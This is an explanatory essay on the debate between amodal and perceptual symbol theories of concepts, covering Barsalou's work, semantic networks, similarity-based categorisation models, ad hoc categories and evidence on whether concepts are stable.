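# Amodal and perceptual symbol systems: how concepts are stored and used to categorise

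## What do the two views disagree about?

Amodal symbol systems and perceptual symbol systems are rival accounts of how people store knowledge about kinds of things and use it to recognise new examples. Suppose a visitor walks into a waiting room and finds a curved sheet of orange plastic on a steel post. She has never seen anything quite like it, but she recognises it as a chair almost at once and knows she can sit on it, although nobody in the room is sitting. Her knowledge must come from earlier chairs, but those provide no simple template. As Pecher and Zwaan observe, some chairs have back support and others do not, some frames are wooden and others metal, and some chairs fold.

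On the amodal view ("amodal" means not tied to any of the senses), when a person looks at a chair, her visual system first produces a perceptual state, a pattern of activity that registers edges, colours and surfaces. Her mind then translates part of that state into a separate code, with symbols for things such as a seat and a support, and compares the result with a description of chairs in the same code. If the two match, other symbols attached to the description supply what she cannot see, such as the fact that people sit on chairs.

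On the perceptual view, the visitor needs no second code. In *Grounded Cognition*, Barsalou (2008) gives the example of someone easing into a chair. The brain captures how the chair looks and feels, the action of sitting, and the comfort that follows, stores these together in memory, and later partly re-creates them. When the visitor sees the orange object, her brain re-creates enough of its earlier states to find a match with what she sees, and then simulates what sitting there would be like.

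The main statement of the perceptual view is *Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999), in which the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued against what was then the standard opinion in cognitive science. Researchers still disagree about whether the human brain contains amodal symbols at all. *Grounded Cognition* (Barsalou, 2026), an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the 2008 review, lists this question among the field's central controversies.

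### The terms of the argument

A *category* is a set of things in the world or in experience, such as all chairs, all weddings or all twinges of envy. A *concept* is the lasting knowledge by which a person represents a category. It is stored in *long-term memory*, which keeps information for years, even when it is not in use. *Working memory* holds the small amount that a person has in mind at the moment. A *conceptualization* is one way of thinking of a category on one occasion, such as what the visitor in the waiting room brings to mind about chairs. A removal man looking at the same chair might think of its weight and whether it stacks. He and the visitor could share a concept of chairs and still conceptualize this one differently.

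Psychologists agree on what "concept" means better than the term's bad reputation suggests. *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a glossary by 52 researchers from several disciplines, defines concepts as relatively stable units of knowledge in long-term memory, and 98 per cent of the group endorsed the definition. Some philosophers, such as Platonists, instead hold that concepts exist independently of minds. In 1999 Barsalou equated a concept with a simulator, his name for a body of perceptual records together with the ability to produce re-enactments from it. Four years later, in *Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems*, Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues declined to call anything in the theory a concept and proposed to describe the mechanisms instead. The present dispute depends little on the definition, since both sides need some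 name for what a person knows about chairs.

A *modality* is a channel of experience, such as sight, hearing or touch. Barsalou also includes the sense of one's own movements and posture, and introspection, by which he means emotions, mental operations such as comparing two things, and the experience of having something in mind when it is absent. So "perceptual", in his phrase "perceptual symbol", covers more than the five senses. A *modal* representation is one that the brain holds in the same systems that perceive, act or feel, and that partly resembles the states that produced it, although researchers disagree about exactly which representations count as modal.

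The two views disagree mainly about *format*, the kind of code that carries a piece of information, as distinct from what the information is about. Scerrati's doctoral dissertation on the two views illustrates format with an example from the philosopher Edouard Machery, in which the same number is written in decimal and in binary. Thirteen is 13 in decimal and 1101 in binary. The number is the same, but some operations are easier in one notation than in the other, and a machine that reads binary can't use the decimal digits until something converts them.

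Machery (2016) argues that the two sides disagree about the format, or code, in which concepts are stored, not about where concepts come from or what they represent. Mahon (2015), who defends the amodal side, makes the same distinction and complains that his opponents confuse format with content. People can think about something as concrete as outwitting a sabre-toothed tiger without necessarily using a perceptual code. A concept's origin does not determine its format either. Someone could learn everything she knows about chairs by looking at them and sitting on them, and then store all of it in amodal symbols. On the perceptual side, Barsalou expects genes to constrain how people store and re-enact perceptual states. The dispute over format is therefore separate from the older one between empiricists, who derive knowledge from experience, and nativists, who think much of it is inborn.

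### From images to codes

According to Barsalou, nearly everyone who wrote about the mind for more than two thousand years considered thought to be perceptual. Aristotle, Epicurus and the British empiricists Locke, Berkeley and Hume described it in terms of images. Images also had a large role in the theories of Kant and Thomas Reid, even though both believed that much of the mind's structure is innate.

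Early in the twentieth century the behaviourists, led by John Watson, argued that a scientific psychology should not study mental states. Ordinary-language philosophers such as Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein criticised talk of inner states for other reasons. Theories of the mind were then mostly theories of images, so the critics attacked images, although their objection was to mental life as a subject of science. Image-based theories of thought disappeared because theories of thought in general did, not because a better account of concepts had replaced them.

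When psychologists returned to mental states during the cognitive revolution, from the 1950s on, they modelled their theories of knowledge on the predicate calculus, probability theory and programming languages rather than going back to images. Logic, statistics and computer science had produced these formalisms in the meantime. Researchers described concepts as lists of features, as networks of labelled links, or as frames, which are organised records with slots for different values. In the 2008 review, Barsalou suggests that the new cognitive psychologists remembered Watson's attacks and did not want to invite more, and that the new formalisms fascinated them.

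Amodal symbols do things that a theory of concepts has to do. They let a theorist distinguish a kind of thing from an individual of that kind, build complex thoughts out of simple ones, and run the result on a computer. Barsalou accepts this and holds his own perceptual theory to the same standard. But he and his colleagues say that researchers adopted amodal symbols largely for theoretical reasons, and that few experiments support them directly. If that is right, it is a reason to run more experiments, since the brain may use amodal symbols even if psychologists adopted them for convenience.

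### Two diagrams

Barsalou contrasted the two views in a pair of diagrams. Both begin with something in the world producing a perceptual state in the brain's sensory and motor systems. This state consists of unconscious neural activity, sometimes accompanied by conscious experience.

In the diagram for perceptual symbols, attention selects part of the perceptual state. The visitor may attend to the curve of the chair's back and ignore its colour and the wall behind it. Long-term memory then keeps a record of the activity of the neurons that represent the curve. This record is a piece of the perceptual state, still in its original code. It can later stand for chairs when there is no chair to look at, which is why Barsalou calls it a symbol.

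In the diagram for amodal symbols, the corresponding arrow leads out of the sensory and motor systems. On this view, the mind *transduces* part of the perceptual state, translating it into a new language whose symbols have no structural likeness to what produced them. Barsalou objects that nobody has explained this translation, or how the symbols connect back to things in the world, a question known as the grounding problem.

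The two views differ on how concepts represent colour. If concepts consist of perceptual symbols, the neural systems that respond to orange when the visitor looks at the chair also represent orange, at least to a significant extent, when she remembers it. The record is *analogical*, meaning that its structure corresponds somewhat to that of the original state, so similar colours should leave similar records. Amodal symbols are *arbitrary*, as words are. The word "blue" is no more like "green" than it is like "red", however the colours themselves are related, and Barsalou says the same of the amodal symbols for them. An amodal theorist has to add the missing resemblance, for instance by attaching further symbols that record how close two colours are, whereas a perceptual code already contains it.

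### Three questions in one dispute

Barsalou describes his opponents as holding that "cognition is computation on amodal symbols in a modular system", independent of the systems for perception, action and introspection. Elsewhere he contrasts his theory with theories in which "relatively static, amodal structures" determine what belongs to a category. These descriptions combine three claims: concepts are stored in an amodal code, thinking has a system of its own, and a concept stays largely the same from one occasion to the next. A theorist can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

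The two views disagree about format, but the answer may differ for different kinds of memory. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn did much to establish that people use mental images. Yet Barsalou reports that in 1980 Kosslyn insisted that the permanent records in long-term memory are amodal and that images exist only temporarily, in working memory. On such a theory, the visitor might picture a chair vividly, in a fully perceptual format, while her brain built the picture from a non-perceptual description. Proof that people have mental images is therefore not proof that their concepts are perceptual, and psychologists still disagree about concepts even though most now accept imagery.

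Whether cognition has its own system, separate from the sensory and motor systems, is partly a question of architecture, but separate systems can still interact. Mahon points out that concepts already interact with the sensory and motor systems on the classic amodal theory. They would be useless otherwise, since thinking leads to action and to expectations about what one is about to see. In *For a cognitive neuroscience of concepts*, Leshinskaya and Caramazza (2016) object that researchers use "embodiment" and "grounding" both for the claim that concepts reduce entirely to sensory and motor representations and for the much weaker claim that the two interact. Leshinskaya and Caramazza call the reduction untenable and say that it is losing support.

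Barsalou gives a large role to association areas, which combine information from several sources, as well as to sensory and motor areas. He denies only that amodal representations in the association areas ever wholly replace the modal ones. Barsalou and colleagues describe the combining neurons as "somewhat amodal", though they add that most still seem tuned to particular modalities. A store separate from the visual system could also, in principle, hold records in a visual format, much as an archive of photographs is separate from the camera. Finding where the brain stores its knowledge of chairs would therefore not by itself show what format that knowledge is in.

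The debate over whether concepts are stable is older than Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols, and Reilly and colleagues treat it as a separate, long-standing debate. Researchers traditionally saw a concept as a default body of knowledge that comes to mind quickly, automatically and regardless of context. Many now think that the task and the situation shape it. In the glossary's example, someone deciding whether a cat is smaller than a microwave thinks about the cat's size, while someone deciding whether to adopt one thinks about its cuddliness or the damage its claws could do to the furniture.

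The example doesn't favour either format. An amodal system could store one long list of facts about cats and use different entries for the two decisions. A perceptual concept could also be fixed, if the concept of a cat were a single unchanging mental picture. Barsalou's theory combines a lasting store in long-term memory with re-enactments that differ each time, so on his view whether a concept is fixed depends on whether one means the store or the re-enactments.

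### Images and words

Barsalou defines perceptual symbols as records of neural activity, which may or may not give rise to conscious experience. A common misreading takes them for pictures in the mind's eye, which makes the theory look weaker than it is. Barsalou and colleagues suggest that the re-enactments behind everyday thinking are often unconscious. The theory is therefore not refuted just because some people report little or no mental imagery, since their perceptual records could work without their noticing. A person who recognises an orange chair but reports no inner picture may still have unconsciously re-enacted earlier perceptions.

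An old objection to images loses much of its force in the same way. Anyone who consciously imagines a triangle seems to have to give it a particular orientation, which makes it hard to see how the image could stand for triangles in general. Barsalou replies that neurons can detect a line without registering its length, position or orientation. Three such detectors, joined to three others that respond to corners of any angle, would represent every triangle at once. This reply works, but the less a record resembles anything one could picture, the more the case for calling it perceptual depends on where it is in the brain and how it got there.

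Theorists use words to write down amodal symbols. A textbook entry for the concept of a chair, for example, might list *seat*, *back* and *legs*. But as Barsalou explains, theorists generally assume that the mind holds close non-verbal counterparts of these words, not the words themselves. An English speaker and a French speaker could therefore share the same amodal symbol for a chair, even though one says "chair" and the other says "chaise".

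Reilly and colleagues likewise exclude verbal labels from what they call a semantic representation, the knowledge about a thing that is active at a given time. Infants who cannot yet speak have such representations, as do some animals and people who have lost words through brain damage. An amodal theorist can easily accept these cases, because amodal symbols need not be words. They are like language in that they do not resemble what they stand for, and the mind processes them in sequence, in structures like lists or sentences.

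## How does an amodal system store and apply concepts?

Suppose a man is tidying a friend's kitchen and picks up a small glazed pot with no handle and some cold tea in the bottom. On the amodal view, he recognises it the same way the visitor recognised the orange chair. Transduction turns part of what he sees into symbols, roughly CONCAVE, HOLDS LIQUID and HAND-SIZED, and loses the rest, such as the exact line of the rim. These symbols fit the stored description of cups well enough, so he classifies the pot as a cup. He infers from the rest of the description that the pot would break if he dropped it, and he puts it away with the mugs.

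Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, describes amodal symbols as arbitrary and able to carry out the basic operations of thought without any grounding in perception. A person needs eyes and hands to find a cup and lift it, but on this view, knowing what a cup is doesn't depend on the systems that control the eyes and hands.

### Lists, networks and frames

The simplest kind of stored description is a feature list. For cups it might contain CONCAVE, HOLDS LIQUID, HANDLE and HAND-SIZED. Reilly and colleagues explain that a feature can concern a thing's function or behaviour as well as its appearance, and that researchers can give some features more weight than others. Older, stricter theories, going back to Aristotle, treated a concept as a set of features that every member must have and that together guarantee membership. By that standard, the friend's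 pot is a cup only if HANDLE is removed from the list.

A bare list also leaves out how its items are related. HORSE, HAY and EAT could describe a horse eating hay or hay eating a horse. A frame in *predicate-argument* form solves this by giving each item a role. In Barsalou's example, the predicate EAT has a place for the agent and a place for the object. The horse fills the first and the hay fills the second, and swapping them produces a different thought. A frame for cups might have a place for the number of handles, with one as the usual value. The man can enter zero for this pot and still treat it as a cup.

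In a semantic network, knowledge is stored as labelled links between concepts. Quillian (1969), in *The Teachable Language Comprehender*, described a computer program, TLC, that he hoped would one day read newspapers and textbooks, though it could then handle only isolated phrases and sentences. TLC kept all its knowledge in one format. Each concept was a "unit" whose first element pointed to a more general unit, so that JOE-SMITH pointed to MAN, MAN to PERSON and PERSON to ANIMAL. Further pointers led to the concept's properties. English words were in a separate dictionary with pointers into the network. Given the phrase "lawyer's client", the program produced the interpretation that a client employs a lawyer, adding the employment relation from memory because the phrase doesn't mention it.

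### Collins and Quillian's experiment

Quillian also meant his program as a psychological theory, and the psychologist Allan Collins worked with him to test it on people. Baylor University's *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, a laboratory text for students, sets out the theory they tested. Its main principle was *cognitive economy*, storing each fact once, at the most general level where it holds. The fact that birds fly is stored with BIRD and not repeated for robins, eagles and sparrows. Exceptions, such as the ostrich's inability to fly, are stored with the particular kind. When a fact isn't stored with a concept, a person looks for it one level up, and each step should take time. To decide whether a robin can eat, they start at ROBIN, then move up to BIRD and then to ANIMAL, where the fact is stored.

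In the experiment, which Collins and Quillian published in 1969, people read short sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false. Some sentences were about properties. In Baylor University's examples, "A shark can bite" requires no move up the hierarchy, "A shark can swim" requires one and "A shark can eat" requires two. Other sentences were about categories, such as "A shark is a fish" and "A shark is an animal". For both kinds, people took about 75 milliseconds longer for each additional level. Collins and Quillian did not predict this pattern for false sentences, because people can reject them in too many ways. For example, people might reject "A shark plays basketball" because sharks have no arms or because the sea has no basketball courts.

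*Typicality* soon posed a problem for the hierarchy. People confirm that a sparrow is a bird faster than they confirm that a hawk is, even though both are one step below BIRD. They also classify typical members more consistently, as *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* reports, and are more likely to put atypical ones in a competing category. People also do not always draw the inferences that the hierarchy implies. Many will agree that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture.

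In 1974 Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips proposed a rival theory without a stored hierarchy. On their account, people compare the features of the two concepts in a sentence, and the more features the concepts share, the faster people answer. A sparrow has more of the usual features of birds than a hawk does, so people confirm more quickly that it is a bird. A theory of this kind could even predict that people will confirm "A penguin is an animal" faster than "A penguin is a bird", the opposite of what Collins and Quillian's theory predicts.

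Experiments with familiar animals can't easily show whether people reason through a hierarchy of categories, since people may have memorised some facts directly, such as that whales are mammals. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic therefore taught people new material in four experiments. In the first, participants studied coloured shapes whose properties formed a hidden hierarchy, and then judged sentences such as "All pink things are empty". The second used nested categories of artificial bugs, and the third a tree of invented categories. The results of these three experiments didn't match the hierarchical model's predictions. The predicted pattern of response times appeared only in the fourth, in which people learned the hierarchy as pairs of made-up names. Murphy and colleagues conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason through it, but find this difficult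 and avoid it when they can. They accept that people sometimes do reason this way. For example, someone who hears that a friend has bought a new kind of dog called a muffelet will assume that it barks, which she can only have inferred from what she knows about dogs.

Some researchers still defend network models. Gruenenfelder (2020), in *The Representation of Coordinate Relations in Lexical Semantic Memory*, varied the false items that people had to reject while they were confirming true ones. If people judge by shared features, they should need more evidence to say yes when the false items pair similar things, which should slow them most on atypical members. Typicality mattered much more when the false items were like "carrot–fruit" than when they were like "carrot–vehicle". But pairs like "carrot–pea", in which the two things are at least as similar, didn't increase its effect at all. Gruenenfelder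 explains this with a sparse network in which typical members have strong links to their category, while some atypical ones connect to it only through another member. For example, a person might get from chicken to bird through hawk.

A network with links of different strengths can therefore accommodate typicality. It also fits the common finding that people recognise "nurse" as a word about 50 milliseconds faster if they have just seen "doctor". The usual explanation is *spreading activation*, in which activity passes from one concept to others linked to it.

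All these results concern how stored knowledge is organised, and they provide very little evidence about its format. If the concept of a shark consisted of visual records linked to others for fish and animals, searching the links could also take 75 milliseconds a step. So although Collins and Quillian's experiment is the best known test of an amodal model, it did not test whether the model's symbols were amodal.

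### Is a cup without a handle a cup?

Once theorists gave up strict definitions, they needed another way to explain how people decide what belongs to a category. Hampton's *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* describes two kinds of model that use similarity. Prototype models compare an object with a summary of the category, and exemplar models compare it with individual remembered members. Other theorists think people rely on something closer to rules or theories about what makes a thing what it is.

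A simple prototype rule adds up the weights of the features an object has. Suppose that, for cups, being concave has a weight of 0.4, holding liquid 0.3, having a handle 0.2 and being hand-sized 0.1, and that an object counts as a cup if its total is at least 0.6. The pot in the friend's kitchen has every feature except the handle, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8 and is a cup. An ordinary mug has all four features, so it scores 1.0 and is a more typical cup.

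But a bathtub is also concave and holds liquid, so it scores 0.7 and passes too. One remedy is to score the object against the prototypes of other categories as well and choose the best fit. An exemplar rule already includes this kind of comparison.

Suppose the man remembers one cup and one bowl. The rule treats each remembered object as a point in a space whose dimensions might be size, depth and so on, and measures how far the new pot is from each. Similarity falls off with distance according to the formula

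similarity = exp(−c × distance)

where c sets how steeply it falls. Take c = 1, with the remembered cup at distance 1 and the remembered bowl at distance 3. The pot's similarity to the cup is exp(−1), or about 0.368, and its similarity to the bowl is exp(−3), or about 0.050. The probability that the man says "cup" is the cup's share of the total:

0.368 ÷ (0.368 + 0.050) ≈ 0.88

If he also remembers a second bowl at distance 1.5, that bowl adds 0.223 to the competing side and the probability drops to about 0.57. Under this rule, how a person judges the same pot depends on which cups and bowls he has come across. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, used a similar rule for analogies. Animals were the points in their space, and their formula for choosing an answer included a negative exponential.

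Both rules work with either amodal or perceptual representations. CONCAVE could be an amodal symbol or a record of the neurons that respond to a hollow curve, and the pot would score 0.8 in both cases. The distances in the exemplar rule could come from lists of symbols or from the overlap between two patterns of visual activity. An experiment showing that people classify by similarity, or remember individual cups, therefore does not help us choose between the amodal and perceptual views.

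### What the symbols are good for

The main argument for amodal symbols is based on what a mind must be able to do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in a *language of thought*, an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar. Zenon Pylyshyn defended a similar view, as did the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who treated human thinking as the manipulation of symbols.

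A code like this makes it easy to separate a type (a kind of thing) from a token (one particular thing of that kind). CUP can stand for cups in general, and another symbol can stand for the pot on the draining board. Joining the two symbols gives a *proposition*, a thought that is either true or false, in this case that the pot is a cup. Barsalou illustrates the issue by comparing a mind with a camera. A photograph of a picnic records the light at each point of the scene without identifying anything in it as a table or a watermelon. Putting a photograph of some snow together with a photograph of a ball also doesn't produce the concept of a snowball.

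Symbols also combine without limit. *Modal and amodal cognition*, a 2023 review, says that propositions are built from simpler elements much as sentences are built from words. Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that this makes thought systematic. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog, because the same symbols can be rearranged.

An amodal system can also reason by working on the form of its symbols. From "all cups break" and "this is a cup", it can conclude that this will break, whatever the cup looks like and whether or not anyone can picture it. Mahon writes that the mind needs "something like a clutch", so that thinking can run without engaging representations of the body and the surroundings. *Resonant Dynamics of Grounded Cognition* makes the related point that leaving sensory detail out of a model reduces the computation and lets a theorist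 concentrate on abstract relations.

Finally, the code doesn't depend on any particular body. Quillian thought that much of TLC's strategy could run on "a computer, a person's brain, or whatever else could do it". A blind person and a sighted person could in principle have the same concept of a cup, in the same format, even though they learned it through different senses.

These are good reasons to think that a mind could work with amodal symbols. They would show that human minds actually do only if nothing else could do the same jobs, and Barsalou argues that perceptual symbols can. He adds that amodal systems do some jobs badly, especially reasoning about space and time, where the programs tend to be cumbersome and break down easily. For example, a person who wants to know whether a sofa will go round the bend in the stairs would probably rather picture it than work through a list of statements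 about its corners.

### How do the symbols get their meaning?

Barsalou's best known objections concern transduction and grounding. He points out that nobody has explained how transduction works, and that neither psychologists nor neuroscientists have found any evidence that it happens. He asks why anyone should be confident that the symbols exist if nobody can explain how they arise.

Barsalou's own paper contains part of an answer. It describes a simple neural network in which one layer of units registers an object's features and a hidden layer develops a code for what the object is. The connections start with small random strengths, and the code that emerges from training depends partly on them, so two networks can end up with quite different codes for the same cup. Barsalou uses this example to show that some neural networks are amodal too, but it also shows that a system can learn to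 turn perceptual input into an arbitrary code without anyone designing a translation. Whether the brain does the same is a separate question, and his complaint about the lack of evidence still applies there.

The perceptual theory has similar gaps. Barsalou acknowledges that it does not specify what the features of perception are, why attention selects some of them, or how the mind computes the fit between two representations. Theorists on both sides have to explain how the man gets from a pattern of light to the feature of concavity, whether the result is an amodal symbol or a perceptual record. The amodal theorist must also explain the change from a perceptual code to an amodal one.

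The other objection is the *symbol grounding problem*, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In many symbolic theories, according to *A test of the symbol interdependency hypothesis*, people understand a linguistic symbol through its relations to other symbols. In TLC's memory, for example, CLIENT pointed to PERSON, and PERSON pointed to other units, but nothing in the program connected PERSON to any people. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner could go from entry to entry forever without finding out what any of the words referred to.

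The usual reply is that a symbol's meaning was never supposed to come entirely from its relations to other symbols. Barsalou and colleagues note that one school of philosophers treats concepts as causal relations between the mind and the world. On a simple causal theory of reference, a symbol stands for cups because cups regularly activate it. The symbol needn't resemble a cup, just as smoke is a sign of fire without resembling it.

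This simple version makes it hard to explain mistakes. In poor light, a bowl may also trigger the symbol CUP. If the symbol stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for both cups and badly lit bowls, and someone who takes the bowl for a cup hasn't made an error. Fodor's solution was that the two causal links are unequal. Bowls trigger the symbol only because cups do, but cups would still trigger it if bowls never did. Philosophers disagree about whether this condition can be spelled out without assuming the meaning it is supposed to explain, but it is a serious proposal about how an arbitrary symbol might refer to something.

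Perceptual symbols also need links of this sort. The man's visual record of his friend's pot resembles every other pot from the same factory, so resemblance alone can't make it a memory of this one. It is presumably a memory of this pot because this pot caused it. Resemblance also doesn't determine whether the record stands for the pot, for cups or for round things in general. Barsalou and colleagues themselves give things in the world a key role in producing and controlling what people know about them. So if the grounding problem is a question about reference, both amodal and perceptual theories face it.

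Barsalou's objection also concerns comprehension, and causal links are a weaker answer to that part of it. People can think about a future event when nothing in front of them corresponds to it. Barsalou asks how they could have any sense of what they are thinking about if their minds only manipulate symbols according to form. A causal theorist can say what the symbols refer to, but that doesn't obviously explain the experience of understanding. The perceptual view looks better on this point, since a partial re-enactment of seeing a cup has something in common with seeing one. But it isn't a full explanation, because Barsalou holds that re-enactments are often unconscious, and it is not clear why unconscious activity in the visual system should give a person more sense of what he is thinking about than unconscious activity elsewhere.

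### Are the symbols redundant?

An amodal theorist could ground each symbol by attaching it to perceptual memories. Seeing a dog would activate memories of dogs, which would activate the symbol DOG, and thinking with the symbol would reactivate the memories. Barsalou replies that the symbol would then be redundant, because the mind could use the perceptual memories themselves to recognise dogs and reason about them.

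This argument depends on the claim that perceptual memories can do everything the symbols did, including combining concepts and forming propositions. Barsalou sketched how they might do this in 1999. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, Barsalou (2020) called those accounts preliminary, said they had received little attention, and accepted that they needed substantial development and stronger empirical support. Until that work is done, the symbols may still be needed. Even if they aren't, they might be useful, because a single symbol that becomes active when someone sees a dog, hears barking or reads the word "dog" would save the mind from searching through separate memories of each.

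Barsalou thought there was little evidence that concepts are amodal. Some psychologists in the 1980s had tested this directly, using tasks with pictures and words, but he cites a comprehensive 1992 review by Wilhelm Glaser, which concluded that concepts have a perceptual character. Barsalou also complains that amodal theories can accommodate almost any result.

Some evidence from patients with brain damage fits the amodal view. *Grounded understanding of abstract concepts* describes patients who can no longer recognise living things, and others who can no longer recognise inanimate objects, whichever sense the researchers test. One would expect the first kind of loss, for example, if the brain kept its knowledge of animals in a single amodal store. But damage to an area that connects several modal stores might have the same effect, so these patients don't settle whether concepts are stored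 in amodal form.

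## Is a concept a fixed record or built for each use?

In one of Barsalou's examples, people don't usually think of newspapers as flammable, but they do when they want to light a fire. They might retrieve a fixed body of knowledge about newspapers and search it for something useful, or they might construct a concept of newspapers that suits the task. Much of the evidence that concepts vary comes from experiments that Barsalou ran in the 1980s, long before he proposed perceptual symbols, and he first explained the results without them. His complaint about "static" amodal structures nevertheless suggests that anyone who thinks people construct concepts for each use should also prefer perceptual symbols.

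### Skunks and roofs

Machery's *Précis of Doing without Concepts* describes a 1982 experiment in which Barsalou tested whether some properties of a thing come to mind whatever the context. People read a sentence containing a noun, then judged whether the thing had a certain property, while Barsalou timed them. They were about equally fast to confirm that a skunk stinks whether the sentence was about the smell or only put the skunk under a willow. But they were faster to confirm that one can walk on a roof if they had just read about a roof creaking under a repairman than if they had read about a roof renovated before the rainy season.

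Barsalou called smell a context-independent property of skunks and being walkable a context-dependent property of roofs. The same object can have both kinds of property. People may think of roundness whenever they think of a basketball, but of floating only when there is water nearby.

One weakness of the test is that the question itself mentions the property. If people strongly associate skunks with stinking, the word "stinks" could quickly bring the fact to mind even for someone who had pictured the skunk under its willow without thinking about the smell. The experiment therefore shows that some facts are easy to recall in any context, but it doesn't quite show that they are always active.

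### Categories made up for a goal

Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that most people have never thought about, such as ways to escape being killed by the Mafia. People make up an *ad hoc category* like this to achieve a goal, and its members may have little else in common. For example, children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket can all belong to the category of things to save from a burning house.

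He compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, such as fruit and furniture. Twelve students rated how typical various items were of each category. The average correlation between two students' ratings was 0.50 for the common categories and 0.56 for the ad hoc ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But when 20 other students wrote down the first four examples that came to mind, the group produced about 20 different examples of each common category and 37 of each ad hoc one. So people seem to have had no ready list of ad hoc category members in memory, even though they agreed about typicality as well as they did for common categories.

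Many psychologists had treated typicality as a guide to how a concept is organised in long-term memory. Barsalou's result weakens that inference, because people can evidently work out which members of an ad hoc category are typical when asked. They may do the same for familiar categories such as birds, but the result doesn't show that they do, since familiar categories could have a stored organisation that ad hoc ones lack.

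The basis for typicality also differs. *Ad Hoc Categories* (Barsalou, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of foods to eat on a diet, where the best examples are those closest to having no calories, although hardly any food has none. Robins, by contrast, are typical birds largely because they resemble other birds.

In Barsalou's account, people draw on a good deal of lasting knowledge to make up these categories. Someone in Glasgow planning a holiday starts with a frame for trips, which has a slot for the destination. She adds conditions, such as being able to get there by train with few changes, and thinks of Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris. The category may be new, but she already had the frame and knew about the trains. If she travels often, categories such as things to pack in a suitcase become established in memory too.

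### How well do people agree with themselves?

In 1987 Barsalou argued that typicality ratings are much less stable than psychologists had thought. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reports that when he compared every pair of people within a group, the average correlation between their ratings ranged from 0.30 to 0.60 across 20 groups. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had reported correlations above 0.90 in 1975, but she had compared the average ratings of two halves of her participants.

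Averages agree better than individuals do. If the ratings of any two people correlate at *r*, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two groups of *n* people:

*n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.5 and groups of ten, this is 5 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.91. So Rosch and Barsalou could both be right. In Scott's data, one group of 31 people had an average correlation of 0.51 between individuals and 0.90 between halves of the group.

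People could disagree with one another even if each had a fixed concept. Barsalou therefore asked people to rate the same items twice, between an hour and a month apart. Their two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.80 on average, and more closely when the gap was short. Other tasks produced more variation. In studies by Francis Bellezza, people listed members of a category twice, a week apart, and the overlap between their two lists was 0.69. When they listed properties of things instead, the overlap was about 0.50. In another of Barsalou's studies, cited in *Flexible Conceptual Representations* (Truman and Kutas, 2024), people defined words such as "bird" twice in two weeks, and their definitions overlapped by only about 66 per cent.

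Barsalou concluded that stable concepts in long-term memory are an "analytic fiction". Machery draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same 0.80, which he considers high enough to be evidence that people retrieve the same knowledge each time. Scott adds that people mostly changed their judgments of moderately typical items. For example, someone might always judge robins to be very typical birds and ostriches very atypical, but change her mind about owls.

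The figure of 0.80 is consistent with either view. Someone with a fixed concept might use a seven-point scale a little differently on two days, and someone who builds the concept afresh might build nearly the same one twice because the room is similar and the list and instructions are the same. Comparing retests in the same setting with retests in a very different one would be more informative.

In some experiments, changing the context changed which members of a category seemed typical. In 1983 Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben had people read a sentence about two secretaries gossiping over a beverage during their mid-morning break. Coffee and tea then seemed much more typical beverages than they did without the sentence. When Barsalou asked American students to judge birds from a Chinese point of view, swans and peacocks replaced robins and sparrows as typical birds.

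Scott and Machery both reply that these people were no longer judging the original category, but drinks for secretaries in the morning, or birds as they imagined a Chinese person would see them. This is convincing for the birds, since the students were told to set their own view aside, but less so for the beverages. People nearly always encounter a word in some context, and if each context replaces the concept of a beverage with a narrower one, it is hard to say when anyone uses the general concept.

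Scott also ran an experiment that supports stability. Usually people rate a whole page of items from one category, so they might work out the category from the list. Scott gave 32 people such lists and showed 31 others one item at a time on a screen, with ten categories mixed together in random order. For the four categories that both groups rated, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95. For the other six, the screen group's averages correlated with Rosch's, from nearly thirty years earlier, at 0.81 to 0.97.

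This is good evidence that typicality doesn't depend on seeing the whole list. But each person at a screen saw a different order, so any effect of the preceding items would tend to cancel out in the averages. Such an effect would lower agreement between individuals, which was slightly lower on the four shared categories, at 0.39 compared with 0.46. Scott attributes this to ambiguous words such as "fish", which can mean an animal or a food. That may be right, though both groups rated the same words.

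### What stays the same?

Machery defines a person's concept of dogs as the knowledge about dogs that she retrieves by default when she classifies, reasons or understands a sentence. Her other knowledge about dogs is background knowledge, which she can use if the default isn't enough. On this account, she first retrieves the default and then adjusts it to the situation. Machery therefore expects some variation, and says that only a very large amount would be evidence against his account.

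Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, suggest instead that the stability of concepts may be an illusion. People may construct every concept each time they use it, so that no idea is ever the same twice. A concept would then vary between people, between uses, and from moment to moment within a single use. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Ciclo de vida de un concepto en el marco de la cognición*, explains that Casasanto and Lupyan support this in a later chapter with Wittgenstein's remarks on games. No single property is common to all games, including chess, football and patience, so they argue that the concept of a game has no core.

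This argument's conclusion about how a concept is used doesn't follow from its premise about the members of a category. Even if no property is common to all games, a person might still think of the same few things, such as rules and winning, whenever she thinks about games, although some games lack them.

Mazzone and Lalumera (2010), in *Concepts*, defend a core of this looser kind, which is stable and general and acts as an "attractor" on more idiosyncratic information. The term comes from the study of systems that change over time, where it means a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Thoughts about dogs that begin with a bark, a lead or a muddy carpet might all settle into roughly the same pattern while keeping some detail from where they began. Mazzone and Lalumera conclude that researchers don't have to choose between stored and created concepts.

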